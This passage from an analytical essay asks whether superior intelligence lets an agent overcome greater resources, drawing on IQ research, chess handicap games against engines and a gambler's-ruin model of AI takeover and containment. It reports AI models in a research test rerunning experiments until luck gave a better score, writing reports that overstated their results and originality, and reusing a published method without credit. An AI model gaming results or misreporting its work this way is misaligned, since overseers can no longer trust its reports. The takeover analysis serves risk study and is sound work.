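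Intelligence alone also accounts for little of the high pay at the top of large companies. If each standard deviation of intelligence adds 15 per cent to pay, a person would have to be about 18 standard deviations above average to earn as much as the chief executive of a large Swedish company. The median chief executive is about one standard deviation above average, and earns that much because a board appointed him to a job that pays it.

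## General intelligence and domain-specific skill in real-world success

Boards and voters choose people to do a particular job, and general intelligence is only part of what makes someone good at it. The reader who objected to Grace's use of chess made this point about politics, and expected elected representatives to be vastly better at it than the median person. Swedish members of parliament are only somewhat more intelligent than average, with a mean IQ of about 113, but they could still be vastly better at politics because it is a skill that people learn.

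The claim is plausible but hard to test. Most adults have never chaired a hostile meeting, negotiated a budget or asked thousands of strangers for their votes, and few would do any of these well at the first attempt. But politicians have no equivalent of Elo ratings, and those who keep winning elections may do so because of the staff and publicity that come with office.

Intelligence could help a politician directly, for instance by letting her work out during a debate what an amendment would do. It could also help indirectly by speeding up learning, so that she gains more from twenty years of meetings than a less intelligent colleague does. Suppose that an average person gains one unit of political skill per year of practice, and that someone with an IQ of 113 gains 1.2. After 20 years in politics, the more intelligent politician has 24 units, an average colleague has 20, and a voter who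 never practised has none. The more intelligent politician is far more skilled than the voter, but only 4 of her 24 units come from her higher intelligence.

If intelligence works mostly through learning, a clever agent has little advantage until it gets some practice, and other people can often prevent it from practicing. Someone who learns five times as fast as everyone else but never negotiates will still be a beginner at it. An agent that could outthink experienced opponents in a situation new to it would be much harder to contain.

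### Intelligence tests and job performance

Employers have tested job applicants for about a century, so research on hiring is the largest body of evidence on how intelligence affects real work. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of this research on 19 ways of choosing employees. It estimated the correlation between general intelligence and job performance at 0.51, more than twice Strenze's figure for income. Thousands of papers have cited it.

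The 0.51 correlation is an estimate of what researchers would have found with better data. Studies usually measure performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors often disagree, which weakens the correlation. Employers also turn some applicants away, so the people studied differ less in intelligence than the applicants did. This range restriction weakens the correlation further. Schmidt and Hunter corrected for both problems.

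Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, concluded that earlier reviewers had corrected far too much for range restriction, and cut the estimate to 0.31. They explained the mistake in less technical terms in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). The correction depends on how much narrower the range of test scores is among employees than among applicants. Only studies that test people before hiring them can measure this, and the narrowing in those studies can be substantial. But about 80 per cent of studies test people who already have the job. Their employers chose them by interviews, references and hunches, which are only loosely related to test scores, so their scores probably vary nearly as much as the applicants' did. Earlier reviewers had applied the large correction to these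 studies too.

Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.25. If employees' scores are 67 per cent as spread out as applicants', the figure behind the old estimate, the standard formula raises the correlation to 0.36. If they are 90 per cent as spread out, which Sackett and colleagues think is more typical of studies of existing staff, the formula raises it only to 0.28.

Sackett and other colleagues then analysed studies from this century only. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) covers 40,740 people in 153 samples and reports an average correlation with job performance of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after it. The corrected figure means that intelligence shares about 5 per cent of its variance with job performance, compared with 26 per cent on Schmidt and Hunter's figure.

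In the 2022 rankings, the best predictors were mostly specific to the job. Structured interviews, in which every candidate answers the same job-related questions, ranked first at 0.42, followed by tests of job knowledge at 0.40. Years of experience ranked almost last, at 0.07, which fits Ericsson's distinction between practice and merely working.

### Replies to the lower estimates

Other specialists think Sackett and colleagues went too far in reducing the correction for range restriction. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023), in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction*, see no good evidence that range restriction is much smaller in studies of existing staff than in studies of applicants tested before hiring. If it were, the studies of existing staff should find clearly higher correlations before any correction. A large 1980 review of clerical jobs found nearly the same uncorrected correlation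 for existing staff (0.21) as for applicants (0.23). Oh and colleagues accept that the old method used too wide a comparison group, but they would shrink the correction rather than drop it.

Experts have used the statistics to argue for both higher and lower correlations between intelligence and job performance. In 2006, Hunter, Schmidt and Le argued that researchers had been correcting for the wrong kind of range restriction, and that earlier reviews had underestimated the correlation by about 25 per cent. An outsider can reasonably conclude that the true figure for employers is between 0.2 and 0.5, and that its exact value depends on facts about rejected applicants that nobody recorded.

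Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates*, suggest why the newer figures are so low. They analysed 649 correlations from four periods and found that the share of variance in performance explained by intelligence had fallen from as much as 42.3 per cent to as little as 2.6 per cent. They attribute the drop to employers using degrees as a rough substitute for an intelligence test, which has made the applicants for any given job much more alike in intelligence.

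If Steel and Fariborzi are right, the low modern correlations are accurate for an employer choosing among today's applicants, but they understate how much intelligence itself matters. The same problem arose in the hypothetical sales firm, where all the staff had similar IQs. An accountant who is slightly cleverer than other accountants may be hardly any better at the job, while a person of very low intelligence could not do it at all and never applies. A contest between very unequal minds is more like comparing that person with an accountant, which employers no longer get to do.

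The correlation between intelligence and job performance depends as much on how researchers measure performance as on how they correct for selection. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability’s demise are the next red herring*, compared supervisors' ratings with hands-on tests, in which people do parts of the job while someone scores them. Intelligence correlated at 0.27 with the ratings and 0.49 with the hands-on tests, both uncorrected for range restriction. The gap was wider in a large United States Army project, where the correlations were 0.15 for ratings and 0.65 for general soldiering proficiency after correction for range restriction. Cucina and Hayes also point out that reasoning ability correlated at 0.27 with how well nearly 15,000 people shot a handgun at a stationary target. Intelligence is unlikely to matter more for that task than for a whole job.

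Sackett and colleagues object that a hands-on test shows what people can do when they try their hardest, rather than what they usually do. This objection is serious for hiring but matters less for a struggle over control, in which both sides would presumably be trying hard. But promotions also depend on supervisors' opinions. If intelligence affects how well people work more than it affects what their bosses think of them, it will increase their competence more than their authority, much as we would expect from Patel's argument about trust.

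### Job knowledge

John Hunter, Schmidt's co-author, tried to separate the direct effect of intelligence on job performance from its effect through learning. In *A Causal Analysis of Cognitive Ability, Job Knowledge, Job Performance* (1983), he pooled 14 studies that had measured ability, job knowledge, and performance. He used path analysis, which assumes a diagram of what causes what and estimates how strong each causal link must be to produce the observed correlations.

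*Cognitive Ability, Cognitive Aptitudes, Job Knowledge, and Job Performance* (1986) reported that in civilian jobs, job knowledge had a correlation of 0.80 with both cognitive ability and performance. If ability helped only by giving people more knowledge, it would correlate with performance at 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64. The reported correlation was 0.75, so ability must also have helped in some other way. The direct effect is (0.75 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.31, which leaves 0.44 for the effect through knowledge. On these figures, about 60 per cent of the advantage of being intelligent came from knowing more about the job.

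Hunter's correlations are very high, partly because he corrected them heavily. Cucina and Hayes used data from Hunter's earlier paper to calculate an average correlation of only 0.50 between intelligence and job knowledge. Different inputs would change the split between the two routes, but other studies also find that much of the effect of intelligence comes through knowledge. In *The Impact of Job Knowledge in the Cognitive Ability-Performance Relationship*, 200 students took tests of general ability and job knowledge, then ran a computer simulation of dispatching trucks. Their job knowledge predicted their results better than their general ability did, and it accounted for the effect of ability.

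Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge (1986), in *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance*, added experience to the diagram, using four studies of 1,474 people who mostly had only a few years in the job. Intelligence and experience had effects of similar size, and both worked mainly through knowledge. Among people with equal experience, intelligence had a considerably stronger effect on how much they had learned. This is close to the comparison that Grace's critic wanted for chess, and it supports the idea that cleverer people get more from the same practice. The study also suggests why years of experience predict so little in the wider research, since people learn far more in their second year in a job than in their twentieth.

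A path diagram assumes the direction of each causal effect and can't prove it. A test of job knowledge is also partly a test of intelligence, because people have to read, remember and reason to do well on it. Some of the apparent effect of knowledge may therefore be a direct effect of intelligence.

Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain-General Models of Expertise*, conclude that cognitive ability still predicts job performance after long experience. If intelligence mattered only for learning, its effect might fade once everyone had acquired the necessary skills, as Ericsson expected for chess experts. Hambrick and his colleagues find the evidence from chess and similar fields hard to interpret because the samples are small and the players too alike.

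### How much workers' output varies

Correlations with performance don't measure how much more a good worker produces than a poor one. For a 1990 paper in the *Journal of Applied Psychology*, John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch collected studies that had counted workers' output. They expressed the standard deviation of output as a percentage of the average. It was about 19 per cent in simple jobs, 32 per cent in moderately complex ones and 48 per cent in highly complex ones, and considerably higher still in sales jobs.

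In a simple job, a worker one standard deviation above average produces about 1.5 times as much as a worker one standard deviation below (1.19/0.81). In a highly complex job, the ratio is about 2.8 (1.48/0.52). Output varies less in routine work because a machine or a procedure sets the pace.

Multiplying these percentages by the correlation between intelligence and performance gives a rough estimate of the extra output associated with each standard deviation (15 points) of IQ.

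| Complexity of job | Correlation of 0.22 | Correlation of 0.31 | Correlation of 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4% | 6% | 10% |
| Medium | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| High | 11% | 15% | 24% |

The table uses the same correlation at every level, which probably understates the contrast. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) examined 630 samples and confirmed that the correlation depends on how complex the job is.

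Even on the most generous figure, someone with an IQ of 160 would produce only about twice as much as an average person in a complex job. That would make them a valuable employee, but they could not do the work of a large team like the Manhattan Project. However, these figures measure how much work people complete in jobs that ordinary people already do, so they tell us little about problems that most people can't solve at all, where the best mind matters more than the average one. The percentages rise with the complexity of the job, which suggests that differences between workers matter more in harder work, and governing a country or outwitting a rival state is among the most complex work people do.

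### Whether skill transfers

A very capable agent that had mastered one field would be more worrying if its skill carried over to others. Psychologists distinguish near transfer, in which training helps with similar tasks, as Latin may help someone learn Italian, from far transfer, in which it helps with very different ones. People have long hoped that chess would improve children's schoolwork by teaching them to think.

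Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet reviewed 24 studies of chess lessons in 2016 and found an average benefit of about a third of a standard deviation for mathematics, reading and general cognitive skills. But hardly any of the studies had given the comparison group another new activity, so the benefit could have come from extra attention and the excitement of doing something different. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (2017), Sala and Gobet examined chess, music and working memory training. The benefits were smaller in better-designed studies and almost disappeared when the comparison group had an equally engaging activity.

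The largest trial of chess in schools also found no benefit to mathematics, reading or science. John Jerrim and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 100 English primary schools either to give their nine- and ten-year-olds 30 hours of chess lessons or to carry on as usual. About 4,000 children took part, and professional tutors taught the lessons during the school day. In the national mathematics tests a year after the lessons ended, the two groups differed by about 0.01 standard deviations.

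Thirty hours is very little compared with the 11,053 that the average Argentine master needed, and the trial could have missed a benefit that faded within the year. But a 1973 experiment offers a good explanation for why even masters gain little outside chess. William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage almost disappeared. Masters had learned to recognise thousands of patterns that occur in chess, which don't help them remember a shopping list or a budget.

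Garry Kasparov was the best chess player in the world for about 20 years, and then went into politics to oppose Vladimir Putin. In 2007 he gave up his run for president because he couldn't find anyone to rent him a hall for the legally required nominating meeting. The chess engine Stockfish is far stronger than Kasparov ever was, but it has no power of any kind and can't play other games, such as draughts.

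Comparisons between superintelligent AI and chess engines therefore need care, because an engine's dominance shows that machines can far surpass people at one task, but not that a machine which does so will be any good at another. General intelligence is still useful outside tests, despite the failure of far transfer. Training in one field doesn't seem to make people more intelligent, but intelligent people learn most fields faster, and that ability would let an agent move from one field to another.

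### One lifetime or many copies

People have to choose what to get good at. Somebody who worked 2,000 hours a year for 60 years would put in 120,000 hours, enough to reach master level in about 11 fields at the pace of the average Argentine chess player. Almost nobody comes close, because people also need time to eat and raise children, and they have to stay in one job long enough to get promoted.

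Some sceptics of AI takeover argue that to gain control of the world, an agent would need to be close to the best at strategy, persuasion, hacking, engineering, research, running large organisations and several other skills. No human has ever been that good at all of them. If eight such abilities were unrelated, the chance that a given person was in the top thousandth in all of them would be one in 10²⁴. The abilities are correlated, so the combination is less rare than that, but still extremely unlikely. The sceptics expect AI systems to specialise for the same reason that an Olympic triathlete would lose a relay race to a team of a champion swimmer, cyclist and runner.

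This argument applies less well to AI, because humans specialise largely for lack of time. An athlete can't spend the same hour practising both swimming and cycling, whereas a developer can train one model on law, biology and programming and then run a million copies that have all three skills. Such a model doesn't need far transfer, because its training can cover each field separately. The relay team is also less reassuring than it seems, because all three champions could be AI systems. The sceptics' stronger argument is that no single AI system would be far ahead of all the others, some of which people might be able to trust.

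Machines can't practise every skill this way. A model can read every published memoir by a politician, but it can't practise winning a particular party's confidence over ten years without spending those years in the party. Skills with quick, checkable feedback, such as programming and mathematics, are the easiest to train. Several of the skills that bring power are harder to train because they depend on slow results and on other people's trust.

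The standard argument for AI risk partly avoids the issue through its definition of superintelligence. Häggström quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A system that was brilliant at science but hopeless at politics wouldn't qualify. This definition leaves open whether the systems people actually build will be good at nearly everything or remain much better at some things than others.

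### A general factor in AI models

If abilities are correlated across AI models, as they are across people, a model that surpasses humans in science is likely to be strong in politics too. In 2023 David Ilić applied the methods psychologists use to identify g to two public leaderboards, one with 1,232 language models and one with 88. A single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance in the models' scores, about twice the share that g accounts for in people. In 2024 Ilić and Gilles Gignac again found a general factor, this time across 591 models and 12 tests, but left open whether it reflected intelligence or only accumulated knowledge and skill.

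Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found much the same pattern across its own tests. The main difference between models was that some were better at nearly everything. A smaller difference, which the group half-jokingly called "Claudiness", was that some models, including Anthropic's Claude models at the time, were good at acting as agents but relatively weak at vision and mathematics. Epoch combines test results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes it as an attempt to represent all of AI progress in one graph, using more than 40 benchmarks.

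A general factor among AI models probably has a different cause from g in people. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both depend on age. Similarly, newer AI models trained with more computing power tend to be better at everything. Many models on public leaderboards are also slightly altered versions of one another. The factor is therefore good evidence that developers have been improving many abilities at once, but weak evidence that one ability produces all the others.

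The cause may not matter much for forecasting. If each new generation of models is better at all kinds of tasks, the abilities useful for gaining power will presumably improve too. But the tests mostly consist of problems with checkable answers, and none measures whether a model could hold a coalition together. We therefore can't infer from a general factor in test scores whether that skill is improving at the same pace.

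### Epoch AI's invention test

People who worry about AI taking control particularly want to know whether models can do AI research, because that would let them improve their own abilities. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of this for Epoch AI. Two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, were asked to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. In the researchers' method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each AI had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

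Neither model came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of it, but its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Owen and Bye accounted for this. It also seems to have borrowed its approach from existing work. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until one scored better by luck, then wrote reports that made their results look better and more original than they were.

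Newer models that had probably been trained on the human paper still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledgment, while Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but abandoned it after some experiments with unpromising results. Owen and Bye infer that both having a good idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks.

The test used only one human discovery, and a published success is a demanding standard. Many capable researchers would also fail to invent something as good from scratch with the same budget. The result is strong evidence that these models could not yet replace the best human research, but it doesn't show how they compare with a typical researcher.

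Other studies found a similar weakness. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents wrote papers on two questions that human researchers had answered but not yet made public. Those researchers rejected both papers. According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 936 AI agents spent 12 weeks doing research and scored higher than recent human papers on rigour and clarity. But only 20 per cent of the agents' studies introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of the human ones.

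Models do far better when success has a clear score. Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude a problem about how a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, with results scored from 0 to 1. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after a week. The copies reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. However, much of their solution didn't transfer to other tasks and models. The winning method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on computer code. When Anthropic tried it on one of its commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*.

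AI agents' ability is very uneven, even within one company's research. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents succeeded on their own at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35 per cent of those that involved launching them, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves finished models to users. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its staff's work and found that none met the standard it would expect of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

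These weaknesses may not last. OpenAI's agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. In a report for METR, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the length of software task that models can complete is now doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as METR's earlier estimate. METR also investigated Anthropic from the inside and concluded, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, probably mostly because of AI's own contribution. Models evidently don't have to match the best human inventors to speed up research a great deal.

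How much an agent with uneven skills could achieve depends on whether a partner can make up for its weaknesses. Suppose a bid for power has five steps, all of which must succeed, and a system has a 99 per cent chance at each of four and a 30 per cent chance at the fifth. Its overall chance is about 29 per cent, and perfecting the four easy steps would raise that only to 30 per cent. Working with a person or another machine that is good at the fifth step would help far more.

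## Whether skill can overcome chance and an opponent's greater resources

A bid for power depends on luck and the other side's strength as well as on skill. Chess removes nearly all of these other factors, since both players start with the same sixteen pieces, can see the whole board, and face no random events. In a war or an election, one side usually starts with more money or soldiers, each side hides its plans, and either can lose because of a storm or a scandal. Chess may therefore make skill look more decisive than it is elsewhere.

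### How much chance a game contains

Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler (2020), in *Measuring skill and chance in games*, compared games by how widely their players' ratings spread, because ratings are further apart in games that involve less luck. They wanted a test that courts could use, since many countries ban or tightly regulate games that depend mainly on chance.

Duersch and colleagues started every player at 0 and updated the ratings after each match with the Elo rule. For each game, they chose the K, the number that controls how fast ratings move, that minimized the average squared gap between the scores the ratings predicted and the actual scores. Chess federations choose K fairly arbitrarily. Duersch and colleagues then calculated the standard deviation of the ratings of players with at least 25 matches.

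The benchmark for deciding whether a game is mostly luck is called 50%-chess. It was made by taking about 4.25 million real chess games and replacing the results of a random half with a random win, loss or draw. The last column of the table shows how many matches a player one standard deviation better than an opponent must play to have at least a 75 per cent chance of being ahead.

| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score with a lead of one standard deviation | Expected score, 99th percentile against 1st | Matches needed |
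|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 279 | 83% | 99.9% | 1 |
| Tennis | 219 | 78% | 99.7% | 1 |
| Chess | 172 | 73% | 99.3% | 3 |
| 50%-chess | 45 | 56% | 79% | 27 |
| Backgammon | 25 | 54% | 69% | 89 |
| Two-player poker | 23 | 53% | 67% | 105 |

Poker resembled chess with three quarters of the results replaced by coin flips. Duersch and colleagues explain that professionals still make a living from it by playing a huge number of matches, often several at once, and looking for weak opponents. The average gap between two poker opponents was 1.32 standard deviations, twice the figure for chess, where players mostly meet others of similar strength. An agent that can choose its opponents needs less skill to come out ahead.

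Range restriction affects this measure too. If every chess player were a copy of Carlsen, chess would look like pure luck. In a separate study of online poker, Lambrecht found that ratings varied less at higher stakes, perhaps because weak players avoid expensive tables.

### Ten thousand hands of poker

Pluribus, a program from 2019, had an advantage over elite professionals at six-player poker, but it took thousands of hands to show. In the main experiment, one copy of the program played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker (Brown, 2019). Pluribus won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the scale of the stakes).

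Experts consider this a very high win rate. But the standard error was 25 thousandths, and a program with no advantage would have done at least this well about 3 per cent of the time. Even this much certainty required a statistical technique that removes much of the luck from the results.

Without that technique, the advantage would have been much harder to see. Suppose the result of a single hand has a standard deviation of 10 big blinds, a plausible round figure for this kind of poker. Pluribus would then be ahead about 52 per cent of the time after 100 hands, 68 per cent after 10,000 and 94 per cent after 100,000. No one fights enough wars for an advantage this small to show so reliably.

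However, a single war contains many thousands of decisions, and luck partly averages out over them, as it does over the hundreds of points in a tennis match. Luck would therefore matter more in a struggle for control decided by a single gamble than in one decided by years of small choices. An agent whose main advantage was skill would prefer the longer struggle.

### An amateur against Stockfish

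Chess players have long played games "at odds", in which the stronger player starts with one or more pieces missing, so the weaker player has more material. The blogger titotal (2023), in *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, used such games to test the claim that a much more intelligent opponent must win whatever it starts with. The blogger, an amateur with an estimated FIDE rating of about 1100, played the engine Stockfish 14, rated about 3550. With equal pieces, the Elo formula gives the amateur roughly one chance in a million.

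With an extra queen, titotal, an amateur, won nine games out of ten against Stockfish by trying to avoid serious mistakes and exchanging pieces whenever possible. On the usual scale, where a queen counts 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, titotal began with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. Exchanging all the bishops and knights left 27 points against 18, or 50 per cent more, and gave Stockfish fewer pieces to set traps with.

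titotal, an amateur, won about half the games against Stockfish when it played without two bishops. He needed about 50 games to win once when it played without a rook, although a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops. A rook starts in the corner and usually matters late in the game, so titotal had to survive the opening with effectively equal forces. Extra resources help much less if their owner can't use them early enough.

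titotal concluded that some imbalance of resources will always be too large for intelligence to overcome. This must be true in chess, since a lone king can't checkmate anyone. But the experiment made the necessary imbalance look smaller than it is. Stockfish picks moves that work best against a perfect opponent, and a perfect opponent with an extra queen would win whatever Stockfish did. It therefore had no reason to prefer a tricky position in which an amateur would go wrong.

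### Leela without a queen

Volunteers who develop another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since trained versions of it to play with pieces missing. These versions practised against programs that imitate human players, so they learned which positions lead people to make mistakes. Leela can now start without its queen and still beat players much stronger than titotal.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players in the world, played three matches against these versions in 2025. According to Larry Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, Nakamura drew a match with an extra queen at bullet speed, where each player has only a minute or two. At blitz, which allows a few minutes, he lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the odds versions on his home computers and wrote most of the reports on them, so he has some stake in their success,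 but anyone can replay the games.

Slower games are a fairer test of what people can do. In November 2025, 19 strong players faced Leela in Jerusalem with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), Leela won 18 of the 31 games it played without a rook, drew 8 and lost 5. Its opponents had an average FIDE rating of 2166. Every human who won had an accuracy score, which measures how closely a player's moves match an engine's choices, of at least 97 per cent. Some players lost with scores above 90 per cent.

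In a blitz contest described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player who could score more than half over 30 games. Leela started without its queen and the human without a knight. Several grandmasters and at least nine international masters tried. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is over 2700, succeeded, scoring 20 points to Leela's 14.

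The table gives Kaufman's estimates of how strong a human has to be to score 50 per cent. Most of the blitz figures are for games with five minutes per player plus three seconds a move. They use Lichess ratings, which run higher than FIDE's.

| What Leela gives up | Lichess blitz rating needed | FIDE rating needed in slow games |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | 2550 | no estimate |
| Queen, in return for a knight | 2800 | no estimate |
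| Two knights | no estimate | about 2000 |
| Rook | 3050 | about 2400 |
| Knight | 3200 | about 2600 |

Carlsen's Lichess blitz rating was 3131 when Kaufman made most of these estimates, so even he would be expected to lose a blitz match with an extra knight, though he would be expected to win a slow one. Thinking time is evidently a valuable resource too. Kaufman estimates from Leela's results without a rook that humans play about 600 rating points better in slow chess than in blitz.

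Players rated below 1500 may need an extra queen and two rooks, worth 19 of the 39 points, to beat Leela, according to *LeelaPieceOdds* (Blass and Kaufman, 2024). In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, Gillen (2025) collected results from thousands of online games at such handicaps but warns that they overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning move on to a harder handicap, while people who keep losing try again, and many play too fast because Leela does. Gillen guesses that this inflates Leela's apparent rating by a couple of hundred points. One reader who had played only about 15 ordinary games beat Leela on the ninth attempt when it was missing both bishops and both knights.

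That reader thought Leela lost because it had so few pieces left that a beginner could check every possible threat. If so, taking away an intelligent opponent's options may work better than adding to one's own strength. People who want to control AI systems by limiting what they can do rely on a similar idea.

### What a knight is worth

An extra piece doesn't have a fixed value in rating points. titotal quotes Kaufman's estimates for games between humans, based partly on his experience of giving students an extra knight.

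| Player who gets the extra knight | Rating lead it cancels out |
|---|---|
| International master, about 2400 | about 1,000 points |
| 1800 | 600 |
| 1400 | 400 |
| 1100 | 300 |
| 900 | 200 |
| Average eight-year-old | about 50 |

An extra knight is worth little to a child, who will probably lose a piece by accident within a few moves, but a master can keep the advantage and win with it. The value of extra resources therefore depends on the skill of the player using them.

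In a contest between humanity and a machine, humans would begin with almost all the resources, but their value would depend on how well governments and companies used them. A large material lead should protect us against a far superior opponent if we are like chess masters, but it may hardly help if we are more like eight-year-olds.

The value of a piece also depends on how the opponent plays. Gwern's *‘AI chess’ directory* lists a 2020 match in which the grandmaster David Smerdon, playing with an extra knight, beat Komodo, then one of the best engines, 5–1. By early 2025 the engine Leela had beaten another grandmaster, Alex Lenderman, at the same handicap by 19 wins to 2, with 3 draws. Komodo was already far better than any human at ordinary chess. Much of the improvement came from learning to exploit people, which suggests that we shouldn't judge what a machine could do to us from systems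 that weren't designed to exploit us.

### Objections to the comparison with chess

Readers of titotal's experiment criticized the comparison for opposite reasons. Some thought chess makes intelligence look too weak. It has few possible moves compared with the real world, and a player can't invent new pieces, bribe the opponent's pieces or keep some of their own hidden. Players also take turns, so a machine that thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for its opponent, whereas in a real conflict it could act a thousand times before anyone replied. They also thought an intelligent agent with few resources would make friends and stay out of sight, avoiding open war until it had more.

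Others thought chess makes intelligence look too strong. A chess player can calculate many moves ahead because the pieces always move according to fixed rules. Predicting the weather a year from now is practically impossible for anyone, however intelligent, and perhaps wars and elections are more like weather. titotal adds that it is hard to defend against a missile with intelligence alone, and that a machine discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while still depending on people for electricity.

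Leela could also lose any number of practice games without consequence, and by December 2025 its odds versions had played more than a million games online. A machine that tried to seize power from humanity and failed might not get a second attempt. It could practise in simulations or on less important targets, but nobody has a simulation that matches world politics as closely as a practice game of chess matches a real one.

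Some people distrust the blitz results. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, one person complained that humans make silly errors at that speed and asked for games of half an hour or more. The reply was that strong players won't play long games for small prizes, and that cheating is harder to detect in them. The Jerusalem games partly address this complaint, since Leela still did very well against masters who had plenty of time.

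Go allows finer handicaps than chess because the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. One commenter on titotal's post estimates that the program KataGo, running on an ordinary computer, would be evenly matched with the world's best players if they started with three or four extra stones. As in chess, the advantage of superhuman play is large but has a measurable limit.

In all these games, the human has agreed to play and can't call in other engines, change the rules or switch the computer off, which favours intelligence. If people could do any of these things in a real conflict, a lead in intelligence that wins at chess might be useless.

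### Ten units against a hundred

The gambler's ruin, a standard problem in probability, can model Grace's example of Charlotte, who is more intelligent, and David, who has more of everything else. Suppose Charlotte has 10 units of resources and David has 100. They compete until one of them has nothing left, and the loser of each contest gives the winner one unit. Charlotte's greater skill gives her a probability p of winning each contest.

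Let h(n) be her chance of eventually winning everything when she has n units. After the next contest she will have either n + 1 or n − 1, so

h(n) = p × h(n + 1) + (1 − p) × h(n − 1)

Rearranging this gives

h(n + 1) − h(n) = r × [h(n) − h(n − 1)], where r = (1 − p)/p

Each additional unit therefore improves her chance by r times as much as the unit before it. Her chance is 0 when she has nothing and 1 when she has all 110 units. Adding up the steps between those two points gives

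h(10) = (1 − r^10) / (1 − r^110)

If p is exactly one half, every unit improves her chance by the same amount, and the answer is 10/110.

| Charlotte's chance of winning each contest | Her chance of winning everything |
|---|---|
| 49% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 9% |
| 51% | 33% |
| 53.3% | 73% |
| 55% | 87% |
| 60% | 98% |

Duersch and colleagues found that a poker player one standard deviation better than an opponent wins 53.3 per cent of the time. With this small advantage, the better player could usually overcome a rival with ten times the money, even though the game is mostly luck.

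David's wealth also matters little. When p is 55 per cent, r^110 is practically zero, so Charlotte's chance would still be 87 per cent if David had a million units instead of 100. The main danger to her is an unlucky start. If she began with 1 unit instead of 10, her chance would fall to about 18 per cent.

This looks like a strong answer to Grace's doubt, but it depends on assumptions that often fail in politics and war. The most important is that David's resources never help him win a contest. In a real war, the richer side has more weapons in every battle, just as a chess player with an extra queen has that advantage in every exchange.

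Under a different rule, which includes this effect, each side's chance of winning a contest is proportional to its skill multiplied by the units it currently has. If Charlotte is five times as skilful as David, she wins the first contest one time in three, and her chance of winning everything is about 1 per cent. Her chance of winning everything rises to 46 per cent if she is ten times as skilful, and to 96 per cent if she is twenty times as skilful. With a skill ratio of 1.22, she would win 55 per cent of contests if both sides had equal units, but here she has practically no chance of winning everything.

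Under this rule, she needs a lead in skill about as large as David's lead in resources. Above that level, her advantage quickly becomes overwhelming, because each win makes the next one easier. So Grace and her critics could both be right, but about different amounts of intelligence.

Charlotte's chances also depend on how much is at stake in each contest. In the original version, with p at 55 per cent, the struggle lasts about 850 contests on average, or 71 years if the two sides compete once a month. David would do better to force a few large contests. If each one is for 10 units, Charlotte can't survive losing the first, and her chance of winning everything drops from 87 to 20 per cent. A government would be following this strategy if it shut down a suspicious AI system at once. Letting many small incidents pass would give the system the long series of small contests it needs.

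In the model, p also stays constant, but opponents learn. Brown notes that after AI systems beat top humans at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, people learned from experience to beat them. Charlotte might learn even faster. David might also refuse to compete, or other people might join whichever side looked weaker because they feared the stronger one. These possibilities could change the answer greatly in either direction, so the model is more useful for identifying what the dispute depends on than for settling it.

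### Where there is room to improve

A large lead in skill is possible only if the task leaves a lot of room for better performance. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter do, but considers the question open.

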